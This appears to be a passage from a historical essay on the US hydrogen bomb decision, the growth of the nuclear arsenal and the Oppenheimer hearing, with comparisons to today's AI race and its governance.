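| Soviet bomb partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
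| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviet test of August 1953 would have ended American restraint. American instruments would have detected that the bomb burned fusion fuel, and Washington would have responded with a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, the Americans would have exploded their equivalent of Mike in April 1956.

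York thought they would probably have been quicker. The programme would have had broader support than the real one had in 1950. Theorists would have spent the intervening years on the problem, and the booster tests would have provided measurements of small-scale fusion. Computers had also improved greatly. Some of the fast electronic machines that Mike's designers could barely use were fully working a year or so later.

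York assumed that Mike had shown Soviet physicists that a much better design than the Sloyka existed. Without Mike, he expected them to take some years longer, until another American superbomb test gave them the hint, so he dated the Soviet superbomb to 1957 or 1958. In the worst plausible world, they find the design when they really did, and the two countries test within months of each other. York considered a gap that small unimportant, because getting from one successful test to a large number of weapons takes a long time, and the United States had more factories to make them.

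The United States could have relied on its 500-kiloton bomb, code-named King, during the interval. Bethe had originally proposed it as a substitute for the Super, and the government kept it as a backup. King was about forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and probably somewhat stronger than the bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, so that test would at most have brought the Soviet Union level with the United States. The Soviet bomb of November 1955 yielded 1.6 megatons at half strength, and at full strength it would have destroyed about three and a half times the area that King could. That is a real advantage, but it would hardly have made a country with a large stock of atomic bombs surrender.

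So York thought restraint would have done little harm even if it failed, and might have brought a large benefit. If both superbombs had come later, Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have dealt with the problem before either country had one, though York put the chance of this at much less than even. He was right to be cautious. Galison and Bernstein found in the minutes of the National Security Council that Eisenhower considered seeking a halt to testing after Bravo. He gave up the idea in June 1954, when the secretary of defense, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed it.

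York and Sakharov therefore hardly disagree. Sakharov doubted that Stalin would have followed the American example, and York assumed that he wouldn't. Sakharov's view conflicts with Oppenheimer's remark to Alvarez. It also complicates York's later Soviet date, because leaders who suspected a trick would have worked just as hard as they did, so the delay has to come from what the Soviet physicists didn't know.

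### Where York's dates are open to doubt

York was partly wrong about Mike. According to Holloway, a Soviet memorandum from 1953 contains no estimate of Mike's power, and its writers weren't even sure that Mike had been a fusion explosion. Bravo and the other American tests in the spring of 1954 seem to have prompted Soviet physicists to look for a better design. By then Soviet aircraft were collecting debris, though historians disagree about how much the Soviets learned from the fallout of any American test. In November 1955 Kurchatov and his colleagues told Khrushchev that they didn't know whether the Americans used the same principle as the Soviet design, but that the size of the American explosions made them think so.

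This correction strengthens York's argument. In his alternative worlds the Americans wouldn't have held the 1954 tests either, so the Soviet physicists would have lacked the hint whichever test supplied it. His worst plausible world therefore looks less likely than he thought.

York's American dates are less certain. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, quote a secret 1952 memorandum in which Bethe wrote that the Teller-Ulam design "came about by a series of accidents". One was the choice of a particular mechanism for George, a 1951 test in which a large fission bomb ignited a little fusion fuel. York describes George as a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. A country that had renounced the Super might never have held that test, and might have taken a long time to find the design. Teller disagreed, arguing that the idea grew naturally out of earlier work and that more effort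 would have produced it years sooner.

Both men were also arguing about whether Los Alamos had deliberately delayed its work, so neither was a neutral judge. But York's argument holds either way, because the Americans would have found the design in time if it was a natural next step, and the Soviet physicists would have needed luck too if it was a lucky accident.

The dangerous case is one in which only the Soviet Union gets lucky. Suppose it tests a superbomb in November 1955 and the Americans have no idea how it was done. They would know that such a bomb was possible, as the Soviet physicists did after Bravo. The Soviet Union held its own test twenty months after Bravo. At the same pace, the Americans would have tested in the summer of 1957, when the Soviet Union would have had few superbombs ready for use. That year and a half would have been uncomfortable, but far less dangerous than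 what Strauss described, which was that the United States might never have had time to catch up if it had waited for the Soviet test.

Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought it ignored politics. He argued that any president who had renounced the weapon would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through. The Soviet government announced the August 1953 test as a hydrogen bomb, and few voters would have cared how much of its energy came from fission. York himself expected the same alarm to produce the crash programme in his scenario. Bundy is right about the political damage, which helps to explain why Truman didn't take the risk, but it doesn't show that the country would have been in danger.

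### The second chance, in 1952

By 1952 the Americans had a promising design and had scheduled Mike for 1 November. In April Acheson appointed a panel to advise him on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, Bundy was its secretary, and its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA.

The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record a discussion on 6 May about a "standstill", in which both sides would freeze their forces. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, thought this nearly impossible, because the two governments would have to define every category of weapon and agree on how to treat replacements and training. Bush suggested a much narrower agreement, in which the United States would promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. This would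 require no inspections, and the Americans would find out whether the Soviet government kept its word.

The panel argued for this in a report it finished around September. It warned that once Mike had exploded, it would be too late to prevent the hydrogen bomb from being developed. A successful test would also show the Soviet Union that such a bomb was possible and push it to catch up. The United States and its allies had more large cities to lose than the Soviet Union did, and their lead in atomic bombs meant they could safely wait. Bush added that a test three days before the vote would be unfair to the next president, who would have to live with the consequences, since Truman wasn't standing for re-election.

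Nitze replied that the Soviet Union would use the pause to catch up and then break its promise. He doubted that the United States could always detect a violation. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into a disarmament agreement. His first objection was the most serious, but it was weaker than it would have been in 1949. The Americans now had the Teller-Ulam design and had nearly finished the device, so if the Soviet Union had tested first, the Americans could have tested their own within months.

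The proposal failed mainly because it had no support. Some of the people who had opposed the Super in 1949 had left government, and others had changed sides. Galison and Bernstein found that Smyth, who had voted against the Super as a commissioner, was by September suggesting ways to exploit the test for psychological effect. Acheson wouldn't try to stop a project with so much momentum. At a National Security Council meeting in October, he and the secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, quickly dismissed the idea, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. The proposal never reached Truman. He hoped to put Mike off until just after the election, to keep it out of the campaign, but his advisers at the AEC concluded that even a brief delay would be too wasteful.

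Stalin might well have refused anyway. The panel assumed that each country could detect the other's tests, but the Soviet Union couldn't even tell that Mike was a fusion explosion, so in 1952 Stalin would have had to take an American promise largely on trust. The two countries would also have had to agree on whether the ban covered the Sloyka, which burned fusion fuel and which the Soviet Union had by then spent more than two years on. If it did, Stalin would have had to give up a weapon less than a year from its first test, and if it didn't, the Soviet Union could still have tested what it would call a hydrogen bomb. The Americans had a similar problem with their booster, which they had tested in 1951 and did not want to abandon.

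Bush's proposal was still worth making. If the Soviet Union had refused, the United States would have lost little more than a few months. If it had accepted and then tested anyway, at least the Americans would have been able to detect the test.

### What made restraint cheap, and whether AI has it

Restraint was a small risk for the United States because it could recover if a rival broke its promise. It already had enough atomic bombs to answer an attack, and its aircraft would probably detect a rival's first test. The rival would then still need time to build an arsenal. In 1952 American planners expected to need about 18 months after a successful Mike test to put the first hydrogen bombs in the stockpile.

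A country that held back on AI today might still have an adequate deterrent if it has nuclear weapons and mainly fears an open attack. Even a rival with much better AI would risk retaliation from missiles hidden in submarines. That protection would fail if AI could find the submarines or disable the systems that command them, and nobody yet knows whether it could. Nuclear weapons are also little use against a rival that gets ahead through trade, spying or cyberattacks. A company that holds back is in a worse position than a country because it has no similar threat to deter competitors from taking its customers.

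The second condition is mostly missing for AI. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run makes no flash for outsiders to detect, and a large data centre shows only that its owner could train a powerful model. Outsiders usually learn what a model can do when the developer releases it, and the leading developers already keep stronger models to themselves. The Mike test revealed a new capability before the United States had a usable hydrogen bomb, whereas a developer can use a new model privately for months before anyone else hears of it. Inspectors who tracked computing power could provide some warning, but only under an agreement that doesn't exist.

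AI also lacks the long interval between test and arsenal. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run many copies on the chips it already owns. If those copies help to design the next model, the developer's lead may grow, and a country that waited for proof of its rival's success could fall further behind while it tried to catch up. In York's alternative worlds, waiting helped the Americans because better computers made a later program faster. Followers in AI have had a similar advantage so far, and the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only months. But the followers could read published research and study the leaders' released models. If a leader kept its best work secret, followers would lose much of that help and might not catch up as quickly.

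Part of York's reasoning does apply to AI. The restraint he described carried little risk because the Americans would have kept working on everything short of the Super, and so could have started on it quickly. A country could likewise refuse to train models above some limit while keeping its researchers, its chips and its work on safety. This would limit the harm if a rival cheated. But the country could also begin a forbidden training run in its data centres at any time, so a suspicious rival might take the promise for a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have done.

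## What drove the growth of the arsenal

Truman's decision in 1950 committed the United States to trying to build a hydrogen bomb, but did not settle how many nuclear weapons of all kinds it would build. It eventually built tens of thousands. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the world has produced more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, 53 per cent of them American and 44 per cent Soviet or Russian. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014).

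The arsenal may have grown because the United States and the Soviet Union were reacting to each other. Scientists may also have kept building weapons because the weapons kept working, and the armed services and laboratories may have created much of the demand themselves. These explanations could all be true, but it matters which was strongest, because two rivals can end a race by agreement, while an organisation that creates its own demand has to be restrained by someone with authority over it.

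### Richardson's equations

The English mathematician and physicist Lewis Fry Richardson turned action and reaction into a pair of equations, which he set out in *Arms and Insecurity* (1949). If *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, then the rates at which they grow are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

- *k* and *l* stand for fear. They give the number of weapons a country adds each year for every weapon its rival has.
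- *a* and *b* stand for fatigue, the extent to which the burden of existing weapons holds back new ones.
- *g* and *h* stand for grievance, the rate at which a country would start to arm even if its rival had nothing. A negative value means goodwill.

If the first country permanently adds one weapon, the second country's arsenal settles *l*/*b* higher. The first country responds to each of those extra weapons with *k*/*a* more of its own, so its original weapon leads it to add another *kl*/*ab*. If *kl*/*ab* is below 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the arsenals level off. The race is therefore stable if *ab* > *kl*.

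The race is stable if, for example, fear is 0.1, fatigue is 0.2 and grievance is 10 for both countries, because *ab* (0.04) is then greater than *kl* (0.01). Starting from nothing, each country at first adds 10 weapons a year. When both have 100, fear and grievance each add 10 a year and fatigue removes 20, so growth stops. If both start with 200, they come down to 100.

If fear rises to 0.3, *kl* becomes 0.09. At 100 weapons each, fear adds 30 a year, grievance adds 10 and fatigue takes away only 20, so both arsenals keep growing. Each country has 172 weapons after ten years, 639 after twenty and 1,909 after thirty, and the growth has no limit.

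### Testing the equations on the stockpiles

| Year | United States, older estimate | United States, official count | Soviet Union, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | | 1 |
| 1951 | 640 | | 25 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | | 120 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | over 2,400 | 200 |
| 1957 | 6,444 | | 660 |
| 1959 | 15,468 | over 12,000 | 1,060 |
| 1961 | 24,126 | 22,229 | 2,471 |
| 1963 | 29,459 | 28,133 | 4,238 |
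| 1965 | 31,982 | 31,139 | 6,129 |

The estimates come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament group. They are higher than the official American count, especially in the 1950s. The official figures up to 1961 come from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents.

The Soviet side fits Richardson's equation surprisingly well at first. A least-squares fit to the sixteen yearly increases between 1949 and 1965 gives a fear coefficient of about 0.045 and a fatigue coefficient of about 0.09. This means the Soviet Union added about 45 warheads a year for every 1,000 American ones, minus about 90 for every 1,000 of its own. But any two quantities that both rise steadily are likely to fit such an equation, and this fit fails for later years. It predicts that the Soviet stockpile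 would level off at about half the size of the American one. By 1986, however, the American stockpile had shrunk to 23,317 of the more than 70,000 warheads in the world, and nearly all the rest were Soviet.

The American figures don't fit the model even in the early years. The same method gives a fear coefficient of −2.2 and a fatigue coefficient of −0.36, and both should be positive. Taken literally, these mean that the United States slowed its buildup as the Soviet arsenal grew and sped it up as its own arsenal grew. By these estimates, the United States added about 5,600 warheads between 1958 and 1959, when the Soviet Union had fewer than 900, but only about 900 between 1964 and 1965, when the Soviet Union had more than 5,000. The official count also shows the slowdown, from 2,593 new warheads between 1962 and 1963 to 80 between 1966 and 1967.

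A defender of the action-reaction account can argue that this test uses the wrong quantities. The Americans responded to what they feared, as in the missile gap, and they feared Soviet armies as well as Soviet bombs. Factories also took years to build, so many warheads of the late 1950s came from factories that Washington had approved after the first Soviet nuclear test and during the Korean War.

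These are good reasons why the Americans wanted a large arsenal, but they don't explain its size. NSC-68, a secret 1950 review of American strategy, projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by 1954, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. The later estimate for that year is 150, so the forecast was fairly close. A threat of 200 bombs could have justified 500 American weapons or 5,000, depending on how planners calculated the number they needed.

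### From a failed design to a "technically sweet" one

When Truman gave his order, Teller's design for the hydrogen bomb used a fission bomb to ignite part of a mass of liquid deuterium, and the burning was then supposed to spread through the rest. Tritium would help start the burning, but making it would mean making less plutonium.

In 1950 Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett recalculated how much tritium it would take to ignite a hydrogen bomb, while the mathematician John von Neumann and his team worked on the problem with ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Teller and his colleagues had greatly underestimated the amount, according to *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter of Anne Fitzpatrick's history of the project. The reactors at Hanford could have made a few hundred grams in a few years if the AEC was willing to sacrifice its fission weapons, but they could not have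 made a few thousand. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, told Congress that November that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 fission bombs.

Even more tritium might not have been enough. Calculations by Ulam and Fermi indicated that if the deuterium ignited, the reaction would still die out. Galison and Bernstein quote Ulam's recollection that Teller once wept at the bad news, and that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad". When the GAC met that autumn, Teller argued that better data might improve the prospects, but he had no new idea. Nearly all work on the Super soon stopped as the theorists at Los Alamos turned to the George test.

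Early in 1951 Ulam took an idea to Teller, who combined it with work of his own, and on 9 March they issued a secret report. Their design used a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel to a very high density, whereas earlier designs had used the bomb to heat the fuel. Nuclei collide more often in dense fuel, so it can burn before it loses too much heat. The energy for the compression came from the bomb's X-rays, which travel at the speed of light and reach the fuel before the blast does. The method, which became known as radiation implosion, made the hydrogen bomb look practical and fairly cheap.

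Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He added that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. People often quote this to explain why scientists build dangerous things, and it describes some of his colleagues well. Teller wasn't on the list of speakers at a meeting Oppenheimer hosted in Princeton in June 1951, but he insisted on presenting the new design for the hydrogen bomb. Teller later reported that Oppenheimer had warmly supported it. Bethe had started consulting on the project in the hope that the hydrogen bomb would prove impossible. He joined in earnest once it looked possible and the Soviet Union might get it first.

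But the remark is a poor guide to Oppenheimer's own views. He made it while defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had good reason to stress his enthusiasm. In 1952 he had also chaired the panel that wanted to postpone the Mike test. Conant didn't change his mind either. When his term on the GAC ended that June, he wrote in his diary of "a bad business now threatening to become really bad". Three weeks after the March report, the Princeton physicist John Wheeler invited Richard Feynman to join the work and told him there was at least a 40 per cent chance of war by September, but Feynman declined.

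During 1950 the Super's opponents had come to rely on its technical problems, and Strauss complained that people who used to object on moral grounds were now objecting on scientific ones. The main effect of the new design, once it worked, was to remove the scientific objections. The moral ones had already failed to persuade Truman.

Technical progress also made it possible to build far more weapons, though it did not require the United States to have 30,000 of them. Smaller bombs could fit on more kinds of aircraft and missiles, and hydrogen bombs needed less fissile material for an explosion of a given size.

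### How target lists became orders for warheads

The historian David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) traces American nuclear planning through the years when the arsenal grew fastest. His later paper in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994) shows that civilian leaders placed few limits on this planning. A policy adopted in 1948 left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president but let the military plan for their use as it saw fit. The government had no detailed policy on how it would use atomic weapons until 1974.

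The earliest American plans targeted Soviet cities and industry. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs added targets that would slow an invasion of western Europe, and in August 1950 they gave top priority to the bases from which Soviet bombers could deliver atomic bombs. The number of targets then depended on how many airfields the Soviet Union had, regardless of how many bombs it had. By 1955 the Americans had identified about 960 airfields, almost five for each Soviet warhead.

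The Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) shows how target lists created demand for weapons. The Joint Chiefs had ordered the study, which ended with tables of the stockpile the command wanted. According to the National Security Archive, the study covered more than 1,100 airfields and 1,200 cities, from East Germany to China. Moscow alone had 179 aiming points. Planners wanted a 90 per cent chance of destroying each target connected with Soviet air power, and they assigned the most important airfields to more than one command in case one failed.

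The number of weapons assigned to each target is still secret, but it depended on how certain planners wanted to be of destroying the target. Suppose one bomber has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. Two would have an 84 per cent chance and three a 94 per cent chance, so a planner who insisted on 90 per cent would need three. At that rate 1,100 airfields would take 3,300 weapons, while a planner who accepted 80 per cent would need only 2,200. Better intelligence also raised the total because it revealed more targets.

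The planners had a rational motive for wanting more weapons. A single Soviet bomber that survived on the ground could destroy an American city, and a commander whose job is to prevent that will always choose to add a weapon rather than accept more risk. But the people who set the required level of destruction also commanded the bombers, and they didn't have to weigh the cost against the country's other needs. In 1948, planners expected 133 bombs on 70 cities to kill 2.7 million people. The first war plan to combine all the services, which took effect in 1961, called for as many as 3,267 weapons, and planners estimated that carrying it out in full would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China.

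Rivalry between the services created pressure for both a larger and a smaller arsenal. In 1957 Army and Navy planners argued that the Strategic Air Command was assigning more weapons to its targets than it needed. The Navy proposed to rely on a smaller number of missiles in submarines, which an enemy couldn't easily find. This was a good strategic argument, and it also favoured the Navy's new Polaris missile. The Air Force tried to put the Polaris submarines under the Strategic Air Command. Glenn Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls a general ordering him to drop his other work because the Air Force had to win this dispute.

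The Army wanted the Air Force to have fewer nuclear weapons but sought a great many for itself. In 1956 and 1957 its leaders were considering a requirement of 151,000, including 104,000 for the battlefield. They expected a typical field army to use 423 in one day of intense fighting.

Eisenhower could have imposed limits but largely chose not to. He believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely the Soviet Union was to start one, and he knew that Democrats in Congress would attack any sign of weakness. In 1958 he did ask what the smallest adequate deterrent would be. The committee that took up the question instead worked out what the country would need to prevail in a war, and recommended a somewhat shorter version of the existing target list.

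The arsenal stopped growing after Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, had his own office issue the requirements for weapons to the AEC. The Joint Chiefs had previously sent them through a military committee. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 requirements would have doubled the stockpile of about 23,000 weapons by the end of the decade, but the stockpile levelled off in the mid-1960s.

This is the best evidence that organisations determined the size of the arsenal. The American build-up slowed just as the Soviet one accelerated, the opposite of what Richardson's equations predict. But McNamara had an easier task than his predecessors, because missiles in submarines and underground silos could survive an attack, which made a smaller force safer. He also only stopped the growth, and the country still had more than 31,000 warheads, far more than the Navy's strategy required.

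### How much Oppenheimer and Teller mattered

Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly even after the breakthrough. In the autumn of 1951 he wanted the physicist Marshall Holloway removed from the hydrogen bomb work and Fermi, Bethe or Oppenheimer put in charge. He didn't get his way, and between October and April he spent only two weeks at the laboratory. Meanwhile he campaigned for a second laboratory, which Oppenheimer and Dean opposed. According to the London Review of Books, he carefully cultivated sympathetic generals and members of Congress.

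The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952, too late to be needed for the hydrogen bomb, since Los Alamos built the Mike device. Its influence came later. Teller's campaign had created an organisation that needed new weapons to design and tests to try them in. He helped interest the Navy in a warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile. When the United States began negotiating a test ban in 1958, he had Livermore's scientists work out how the Soviet Union might evade any monitoring system.

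Eisenhower came to distrust this kind of salesmanship. In his farewell address he warned that a "scientific technological elite" might capture public policy. When York later asked whom he meant, Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun.

Oppenheimer, like Teller, wanted more nuclear weapons, though he favored a different kind. The GAC report that opposed the Super also recommended more fission bombs. Late in 1950 Oppenheimer chaired a panel on long-range objectives that told the government to concentrate on making fission weapons smaller and more efficient, for use on the battlefield as well as in all-out war. He also helped write the Vista report of early 1952, which urged the country to prepare for battlefield nuclear war in Europe and depend less on strategic bombing. The Air Force saw this as an attack on its main mission, and its leaders began looking into Oppenheimer's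 left-wing past.

Oppenheimer's advice didn't help to limit the arsenal, if that was its aim. A strategy based on battlefield weapons calls for many more of them than one based on large hydrogen bombs. The number of weapons set aside for NATO's commanders rose from 80 in 1952 to more than 3,500 in 1958. This growth had other causes too, chiefly that western European governments didn't raise the armies they had promised. Oppenheimer can't have foreseen the 151,000 weapons on the Army's list, but he had supported the kind that made up most of it.

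*Igniting the Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick, 1999) argues that individual people created the American weapons system, rather than an inevitable advance of technology. This is right about the laboratories. Without Teller and Ulam, the hydrogen bomb might have come years later, and without Teller there might have been no Livermore. But military officers working from a target list decided how many weapons the country would have, not Teller or Oppenheimer, and Eisenhower shared responsibility when he let them. McNamara probably had more effect on the number of warheads than either physicist, because he controlled the orders.

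### Profit in place of military orders

In October 2026, in number 477 of his newsletter *Chartbook*, Adam Tooze argued that profit and finance drive AI, whereas the state drove the bomb. Company spending supports his argument. Fortune reported that month that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but data centres account for much of the increase.

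Armed forces are still minor customers by comparison, though their demand is growing. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $800 million would be about 0.2% of what the four large technology companies invested that year.

Like the countries in Richardson's model, AI companies spend more when their rivals do. They differ in the fatigue coefficient, which measures how much an existing stock slows further growth. Warheads earn nothing to offset their cost, but a data centre can earn money. As long as investors expect a profit, a company that builds more can also raise more money, so its existing stock may speed up growth instead of slowing it. That makes the race less stable than the one Richardson described.

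The AI building boom could also end more suddenly. By October it had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Nobody expected the Strategic Air Command's bombs to make a profit, but investors in AI can cut off the money, even without a treaty, if customers don't eventually pay enough.

AI developers feel much the same attraction to a problem that is close to being solved as the nuclear physicists did. Tallarita's November 2026 essay found that AI developers also give some of the same reasons for continuing, despite similar fears. The history of the hydrogen bomb supports his argument on one point, since Feynman's refusal to work on it made no visible difference. But the physicists' motives would have produced very little without government money, and for most of 1950 the project was close to failing for technical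 reasons. AI developers have had no such year recently. Each new model works well enough to sell and to justify the next one. Critics who rest their case on what AI can't do may therefore lose their strongest argument, as the hydrogen bomb's opponents did in 1951.

The Strategic Air Command's way of generating demand for weapons applies only to military AI, because an armed service can set its own requirements and have the government pay, while a commercial developer has to find customers. AI that identifies targets faster could lengthen target lists, much as better intelligence did in the 1950s. A defence minister could respond as McNamara did, by taking the power to set requirements away from the people who will use the weapons.

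McNamara could hold down the number of warheads because the government was the only buyer and his office had taken control of how many it ordered. Nobody has that control over commercial AI. Technology companies buy chips with their own and their investors' money, so a government that wanted to slow them down would first have to give itself the power to refuse permission, for instance by licensing the largest data centres.

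## The Oppenheimer hearing and the independence of expert advice

Advice is independent if the adviser can give an unwelcome judgement without losing access to the information the advice depends on. In the nuclear programme, that access required a security clearance, which is government permission to see secret material. Oppenheimer kept his clearance for four years after opposing the hydrogen bomb. President Eisenhower suspended it in December 1953, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) revoked it the following June. By then Oppenheimer had left the General Advisory Committee (GAC) and was only an occasional consultant.

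### Borden's letter and Strauss's part

William Borden was a young lawyer who had run the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. On 7 November 1953, after he had left that job, he wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (Borden, 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer (November 7, 1953)*). He relied partly on Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before 1943, whom the FBI had known about for years. He also treated Oppenheimer's policy advice as evidence of spying, claiming that Oppenheimer had resisted every postwar effort to make more material for atomic bombs. That claim was false, since in October 1949 Oppenheimer's own committee had recommended more work on producing uranium-235 and plutonium.

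The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* quotes the FBI's assessment that Borden had distorted many of the facts, though the bureau still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official thought Borden's letter contained nothing new. But Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists in the government, and the White House feared he would accuse the president of ignoring the charges. On 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets.

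Strauss had wanted Oppenheimer out for months. He disagreed with Oppenheimer about most nuclear questions and also had a personal grievance, because at a congressional hearing in 1949 Oppenheimer had ridiculed his worries about exporting radioactive isotopes. When Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the AEC in 1953, Strauss told the president he couldn't do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme. That December Strauss let Oppenheimer choose between resigning and facing a hearing, and gave him an evening to decide. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* quotes his reply that resigning would mean agreeing he was "not fit to serve this government".

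### The charges

*K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953) set out the charges. Most of them concerned the years before 1943, when Oppenheimer had given money to communist causes and several people close to him, including his wife and brother, had been party members.

The most serious charge involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. Smyth (1954) recounts in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that in late 1942 or early 1943, George Eltenton asked Chevalier to find out whether Oppenheimer would give the Soviet Union technical information. Oppenheimer refused outright but didn't report the approach until August 1943. He then withheld Chevalier's name and falsely told a military intelligence officer that there had been three approaches. He named Chevalier only in December, when Groves ordered him to.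 In 1946 he admitted to the FBI that he had made up the earlier story.

Nichols also accused Oppenheimer of opposing the hydrogen bomb both before and after Truman's decision, and of persuading other scientists not to work on it. He alleged that Oppenheimer had departed from his "proper role as an adviser" by having the GAC's reports passed to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn the staff against the weapon.

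### Teller's testimony

A three-member board heard about forty witnesses between 12 April and 6 May 1954. Its chairman was Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army. Before the hearing, the board spent a week reading Oppenheimer's FBI file with the AEC's lawyer. Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw the file, and the FBI listened to his conversations with them.

In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal. But he had often found Oppenheimer's actions confusing, and wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Gray then asked whether granting Oppenheimer clearance would endanger the country. Teller replied that he saw no reason to deny clearance if the question was about Oppenheimer's intentions, but that it would be wiser not to grant it if the question was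 about his wisdom and judgement since 1945.

A security clearance is supposed to depend on whether someone will keep secrets, but Teller's answer made Oppenheimer's depend on whether he had given good advice. An independent adviser shouldn't have to fear losing a clearance because others think the advice was bad.

Teller's testimony probably didn't decide the case. Wellerstein (2012), in *Edward Teller on "Loyalty" (1948)*, finds no evidence that it changed anyone's mind. It took up 18 of the transcript's 992 pages, while Oppenheimer's took up 230 and did far more damage, because he contradicted himself and admitted lying. Wellerstein also found a 1948 letter in which Teller hesitated to return to Los Alamos, fearing that loyalty investigators would hold his reading and his communist acquaintances against him.

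### The votes

The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commissioners voted four to one.

| | Was he loyal? | His conduct over the hydrogen bomb | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Thomas Morgan (board) | Yes | Counted against him | Deny |
| Ward Evans (board) | Yes | Did not hinder the weapon | Restore |
| Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell (AEC) | No finding | Gave his opinions no weight, by their account | Deny |
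| Thomas Murray (AEC) | No | Rejected the charge | Deny |
| Henry Smyth (AEC) | Yes | Found no evidence for the charge | Restore |

Evans was a chemist and Smyth a physicist, and they were the only scientists among the eight.

Murray judged Oppenheimer's loyalty the most harshly, defining loyalty as obedience to the security rules. But Murray (1954) also gave one of the best defences of independent advice, arguing that the government could require a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm, and that punishing people as security risks for errors of judgement would be "unwise, unjust, and dangerous".

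### What was a fair question and what was punishment

Oppenheimer had lied to a security officer in 1943 about an attempt at espionage, and even Smyth called this inexcusable. He had also visited Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) argued that he must have lied either to the officer or to the board in 1954. The rules had also become stricter. An executive order of April 1953 required a person's employment to be "clearly consistent" with national security, so loyalty was no longer enough. Groves, who had cleared Oppenheimer during the war, testified that he wouldn't do so under the law as it stood in 1954. An official could therefore have honestly decided against Oppenheimer because of the Chevalier affair alone.

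Smyth thought the only proper question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets. Investigators had watched him for much of eleven years, opening his mail and tapping his telephone, and had no indication that he had ever revealed any. His account of the Chevalier affair had also stayed the same since 1946.

The government's own record supports Smyth. When the AEC cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, Strauss was already a commissioner and most of the information about Oppenheimer's past was in the file. The main new charges were about the hydrogen bomb. Gray and Morgan cleared him of the specific accusations that he had obstructed the bomb, but still held his lack of enthusiasm against him. Time's *THE ATOM* reported that they also worried he had "departed his role as scientific adviser" to press convictions that weren't purely technical.

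The commission's majority wrote that neither they nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. This is hard to reconcile with the board's report, which gave his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one of its reasons for doubt. One of the majority's six examples of bad character also came from that debate. Oppenheimer hadn't told the AEC about a letter in which Seaborg said he couldn't conclude that the country should hold back from developing the weapon. Smyth replied that it made little sense for Oppenheimer to suppress the letter and then hand it over with the committee's files.

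The commissioners announced their decision on 29 June 1954, one day before Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant expired. Rabi had told the board that if the government didn't want Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop consulting him. Gray and Morgan agreed that this would have been sensible, but thought the rules required them to make a finding. An active clearance would have let other agencies keep consulting him. But without evidence that he leaked secrets, defending the AEC's decision on that ground comes close to saying that other officials shouldn't hear his views.

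The Chevalier affair was a fair security question, but officials had known about it for ten years. They reopened it mainly because Oppenheimer's advice had made him powerful enemies, and fear of McCarthy made those enemies harder to resist.

Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision on 16 December 2022. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules in ways that made the proceeding unfair. She didn't rule on whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance.

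### What happened to advice afterwards

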